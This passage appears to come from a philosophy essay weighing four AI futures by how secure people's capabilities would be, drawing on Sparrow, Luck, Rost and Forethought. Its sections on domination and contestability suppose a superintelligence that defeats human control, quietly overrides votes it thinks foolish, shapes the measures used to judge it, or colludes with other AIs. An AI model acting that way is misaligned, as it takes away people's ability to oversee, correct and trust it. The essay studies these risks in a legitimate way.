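This security requires people to spend time keeping up their skills, and it exposes them to whatever their neighbours do with powerful systems that nobody can recall. Communities can also dominate their members, for instance if a village council controls the only server and dislikes one of the families. A good ownership future would need police, courts and the freedom to move to another village.

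An ownership future might also lose out to rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. An ownership future surrounded by such countries would be less secure than it seemed to the people living in it.

### Why Sparrow calls a friendly AI a master

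The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account of domination to argue that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot control that power.
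3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
4. Its friendliness would affect whether it wanted to interfere, but not whether it could.
5. People could not check its power, because it could outwit any attempt to limit or overthrow it.
6. Therefore even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, who would live as its pets.
7. People's freedom is therefore a strong reason not to create one.

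The fifth step is meant to cover an AI that consults people before it acts. A government must listen to its citizens and give way if they remain unconvinced, and as a last resort they can overthrow it. People could only hope that a superintelligence would keep listening. Sparrow takes the assumption that a superintelligence could defeat human control from other writers, so the step is true by stipulation for the superintelligence future.

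Political control is especially hard to judge here. People could seem to be above that threshold if the AI let them hold elections and carried out whatever they decided, but they would govern themselves only with its permission, however long that lasted.

Sparrow expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and to find planning harder because they would worry about its reaction. Both effects occur only if people doubt the AI's goodwill. People who knew it would be kind whether or not they pleased it would have no reason to pander. They would still be dominated in Sparrow's sense, so his argument does not depend on these effects.

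He accepts that becoming an AI's pets might be worth it if the benefits were spectacular. He therefore identifies a serious drawback but doesn't show that it always outweighs the benefits.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also want God not to exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow God, and people could not face God as equals. God's perfect goodness would not change this, since Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Luck thinks that people who would welcome God's existence must reject one of the argument's premises, and suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free.

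To support this, Luck imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can do so when that is right, and it stops the attack. The AI in the second future dominates people, yet that future is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while still allowing someone to step in for the right reasons.

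Luck gives parenting as a more ordinary example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' power over their children would sacrifice things that matter more, such as intimacy and good care. She therefore wants child-rearing to minimize domination, even though some will remain.

The comparison with God works against anyone who thinks domination is always decisive. Some people will accept the conclusion and prefer a world without God. Others can reply that Luck's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good and might be wrong. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

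The other examples justify less power than the AI has in the superintelligence future. The attack on the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but this does not require an AI that also controls everyone's food and medicine. Parents' power over children is limited, since children grow up and leave home, and courts can remove them from cruel parents. Luck accepts that adults differ from children in this respect. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its drawbacks, and an assessor should still record the drawbacks.

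### An AI that could not want to stop

Sparrow distinguishes an AI whose design makes it unable to want to withdraw its help from one that merely never wants to. He thinks the second kind still dominates people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. An AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that it would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

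Luck's answer to the first doubt is persuasive. Most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

A reading program on the blind woman's own device does not dominate her, because it has no will that could turn against her. An AI that can never choose to stop seems to be in a similar position. It is able to cut people off, but nothing could lead it to do so, so it would not dominate them through the threat of withdrawal, provided that nobody could change its design. If its developers could retrain it, they would hold that power instead. People would also need good evidence that the AI could not choose to stop, or they would have reason to behave as if it could.

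Withdrawal is only one way to interfere. An AI that always wants to help may still decide what counts as help. It might refuse to support a dangerous expedition, or quietly ignore a vote it thought foolish, and sincerely believe that both were in people's interests. To remove that power too, its designers would have to make it unable to go against people's decisions. People could then overrule it, so they would no longer be living in the superintelligence future. It would also be the AI that Luck warns about, which could not stop the attack on the aliens.

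### Contesting a far more capable agent

If an AI is not limited in this way, people need a way to contest what it does. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled can think in roughly comparable ways. Citizens can follow a judge's two-hundred-page opinion with enough effort, because they reason as the judge does.

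Rost considers an AI with limited authority, which humans may formally suspend or dismiss and which at least tries to do its job. Those assumptions are more favourable than those of the superintelligence future, but Rost still finds serious failures. A central bank, for example, is subject to three checks: it publishes its reasoning, it answers questions from the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. If the published reasoning is obscure, the other two checks still work. But all three depend on somebody being able to judge the bank's performance, so they fail together when the overseers cannot. Similarly, if overseers can't judge an AI's performance, they can't tell when to overrule it, and their legal right to do so is of little use.

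Better tools might reveal reasoning that is merely hidden. Rost is more concerned about reasoning that humans could not follow even if they saw all of it. He thinks that in that case nobody yet knows what it would mean to contest a decision, and political philosophers need new theory more than better institutions.

A critic may object that an AI nobody can understand was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. Rost answers that the test isn't rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to stop oversight from working, so it is true almost by definition that oversight fails across a radical gap. It remains an open question whether a real superintelligence would be that far beyond human judgment in every area.

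In many areas, people could contest results without following the reasoning behind them. A diabetic who does not understand her pump's calculations can still tell that she keeps fainting. The blind woman can notice that her letters never mention complaints against the AI. Judging by results works less well for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. A superintelligence might also be able to shape the measures people use to judge it.

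People could also ask another AI of similar ability to argue their side. Rost suggests that several systems checking each other might ease some of the problems. Competition among AIs might protect people the way competition among farmers protects a city-dweller, but only if the AIs did not collude and none could defeat the rest. Again, this future would differ from the one with a single AI that nobody can overrule.

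### Probability and power

Suppose the superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending its help. Someone born into that future has a 99.99% chance of keeping her capabilities for 80 years. In the ownership future, servers break, councils mismanage money and skills fade, so suppose the yearly risk of losing her capabilities is 0.1%, which would give her a 92% chance of keeping them for as long. If security means the probability of keeping a capability, the superintelligence future is much better than the ownership future and may well be the best of the four.

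If security means that nobody has the power to take a capability away, the superintelligence future is the worst. A single agent could deprive everyone of all ten capabilities at once, with no rival, court or election to stop it. Companies in the rental future at least face competitors and a government. The two rankings measure different things, so an assessor should record both.

These figures stipulate that the AI is benevolent, but people deciding today whether to create it cannot be certain that it would be. Suppose they are 90% confident, and expect a malevolent AI to take their capabilities away within a lifetime. Their chance of keeping those capabilities then falls to about 90%, slightly below the 92% of the ownership future. On these numbers, a risk of malevolence above about 8% reverses the ranking, even for someone who cares only about this probability.

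The losses would also differ in kind. In the ownership future, about one person in twelve loses a capability at some point, and neighbours can usually help them, whereas a malevolent superintelligence would leave nobody able to help.

### A future without AI

People also lose capabilities where there is no AI. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, mentions the millions of children who die every year from diseases that are easy to prevent. Many other people, like the vulnerable households in the Indonesian study, could easily become poor. Most people alive today would not meet a demanding standard of security.

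It would be unfair, though, to compare the world as it is with four futures in which everyone starts above every threshold. The assessor should also imagine a future without AI in which governments have ended poverty and made existing medicine available to everyone. People there would be much more secure than most people are now, but some would still die young of diseases nobody had learned to cure.

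On probability, all four AI futures could do better than today's world for as long as they lasted. The superintelligence future might do better than the improved one too, if its AI cured most diseases. But an assessor also has to ask where people would end up if they lost the AI:

- In the rental future, people who had kept their skills would return to roughly the life they would have had without AI. If they had lost their skills, they would be worse off than if AI had never existed.
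- In the state-guarantee future, they would also have no jobs to return to, and might face a government with automated police.
- In the ownership future, they could go back to older methods with the least difficulty, so the main way it could turn out worse than a future without AI is through misuse of the systems people own.
- In the superintelligence future, they would have whatever the AI chose to leave them, which might be nothing.

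In terms of domination, disease is less objectionable than a supplier, because bacteria have no will and dominate nobody. But poverty puts people in the power of employers, landlords and relatives, as Vasanti was in the power of her brothers. A benevolent superintelligence could free all these people from those who dominate them now, but it would hold more power over them than any of their current dominators do. Sparrow concedes that this might sometimes be worth it, which is of practical importance to a woman whose husband beats her.

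### Verdicts on the five futures

Every future would fail under the binary view of security, so the table uses a milder version, in which people lack a capability if it is seriously insecure.

| Future | Security as part of the capability | Security as a separate score | Security only as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | Fails unless the law binds the companies | High level, but low on both probability and power without safeguards | Good if the services last |
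| State guarantee | Passes while citizens can enforce their rights | High level; security may start high and fall | Good while the state keeps its promise |
| Ownership | Passes most clearly | Perhaps a lower level; fairly high on probability and highest on power | Good, with frequent small losses |
| Superintelligence | Passes on probability, fails on power | Highest level and probability; lowest on power | Best, if the AI really is benevolent |
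| No AI, with poverty ended | Passes for many people, but not for those at high risk of disease | Lower level; middling on probability and fairly high on power | Good for most, but worse than an AI future that lasts |

Someone who values security only as a means would, looking back, find nothing wrong with a future in which people rented their capabilities and the companies never stopped providing them. But if she were choosing that future in advance, she would have to count the 8% chance of a shared failure.

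The separate score is the most useful of the three for comparing futures. It shows that the rental future needs firmer guarantees, that the future without AI needs better medicine, and that more reliability would not improve the superintelligence future where it is weakest.

### How many futures still count as good

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and at peace. The description does not specify who could end this. Some version of each of the four AI futures might fit it, so a security requirement would distinguish between futures that otherwise look equally good.

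Forethought argues that a single flaw can remove much of a future's value, and illustrates this with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. Adding security as a sixth factor would halve the average to about 1.6%.

Multiplying by security is probably too harsh, because it would make a future with no security worthless even if its people lived long and happy lives. The man with the epilepsy implant still gained something real. Security is also unlikely to be independent of the other factors, since people with more control over their lives tend to be harder to cut off. Setting a minimum level of security, while still scoring the futures that fall below it, would narrow the range of good futures without treating all the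 rest as equally bad.

How many futures a security requirement rules out depends on how security relates to capabilities. If security is only a means, the requirement excludes no future in which people keep their capabilities. If security is strictly part of a capability, the requirement excludes every future and every society that has ever existed, so it can't help choose among them. A separate minimum level of security falls between these two readings. It would admit the ownership future and well-protected versions of the rental and state-guarantee futures. It would admit the superintelligence future only if the minimum concerned just the probability that people keep their capabilities.

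A more modest requirement is that people can recover from a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this outcome. A rental future in which people keep their skills would meet the requirement, even though the companies might fail. The superintelligence future would not, because nobody there could take back control if the AI changed. People in the ownership future could still create a superintelligence later, when they had better evidence about how it would behave, but people who had already created one could not reverse that decision unless it let them.
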